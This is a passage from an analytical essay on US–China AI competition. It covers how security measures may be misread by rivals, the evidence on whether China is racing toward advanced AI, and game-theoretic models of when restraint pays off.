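Protection against theft affects a rival differently from protection against sabotage. A laggard that can steal a finished model doesn't need to build one. If better security prevents the theft, the laggard may give up or spend more on its own research. Outsiders can't easily tell the two kinds of protection apart, because guards and isolated networks help with both. The laggard may therefore think the leader is preparing an unstoppable bid for dominance, even if the leader only means to protect its trade secrets.

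For now there is little evidence for or against any of this. The argument relies on comparisons with nuclear weapons, and no government has publicly set out what kind of AI project it would attack.

### Whether China is racing

Americans who oppose a slowdown often argue that China would press ahead. Some Chinese companies do have large ambitions. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said he is aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards AI that surpasses people. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a small gap like this is the dangerous case.

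The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, with a target of more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. This focus suggests that China may not be racing its rivals to a decisive breakthrough, though it could be pursuing one without announcing it. Spreading AI through industry also gives the government a reason to support the companies building the best models.

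China's pace of AI development doesn't show whether it wants to race, because American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips. A country that wants to race but can't get the chips may look much like one that doesn't want to. Public statements are not much more reliable. A founder who talks about general intelligence may be trying to attract researchers and investors, and officials who call for cooperation may want looser export controls.

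Knowing whether China is racing to develop AI wouldn't be enough for Washington to decide what to do, because the effect of American restraint depends on why China is racing. If China is racing because the United States is, it may slow down when the United States does, but if it is racing for its own economic benefit, American restraint will make little difference. China's reaction coefficient is positive in the first case and close to zero in the second, though its current speed could be the same in both. China's response to an American slowdown would be better evidence than any official plan, but so far there has been no national slowdown.

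The belief that China is racing can also help make it true. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each side races only because it expects the other to, and both would be better off pacing. During the missile gap, the United States built hundreds of missiles partly out of fear of a Soviet force that barely existed. If an American government made the opposite mistake and held back while China raced, it would lose some of its lead. In the model's example, a leader loses only 1.5% by making that mistake, provided that it notices when its rival has drawn level and starts racing again. Without inspections or a reliable view of unreleased Chinese models, the United States might not notice in time.
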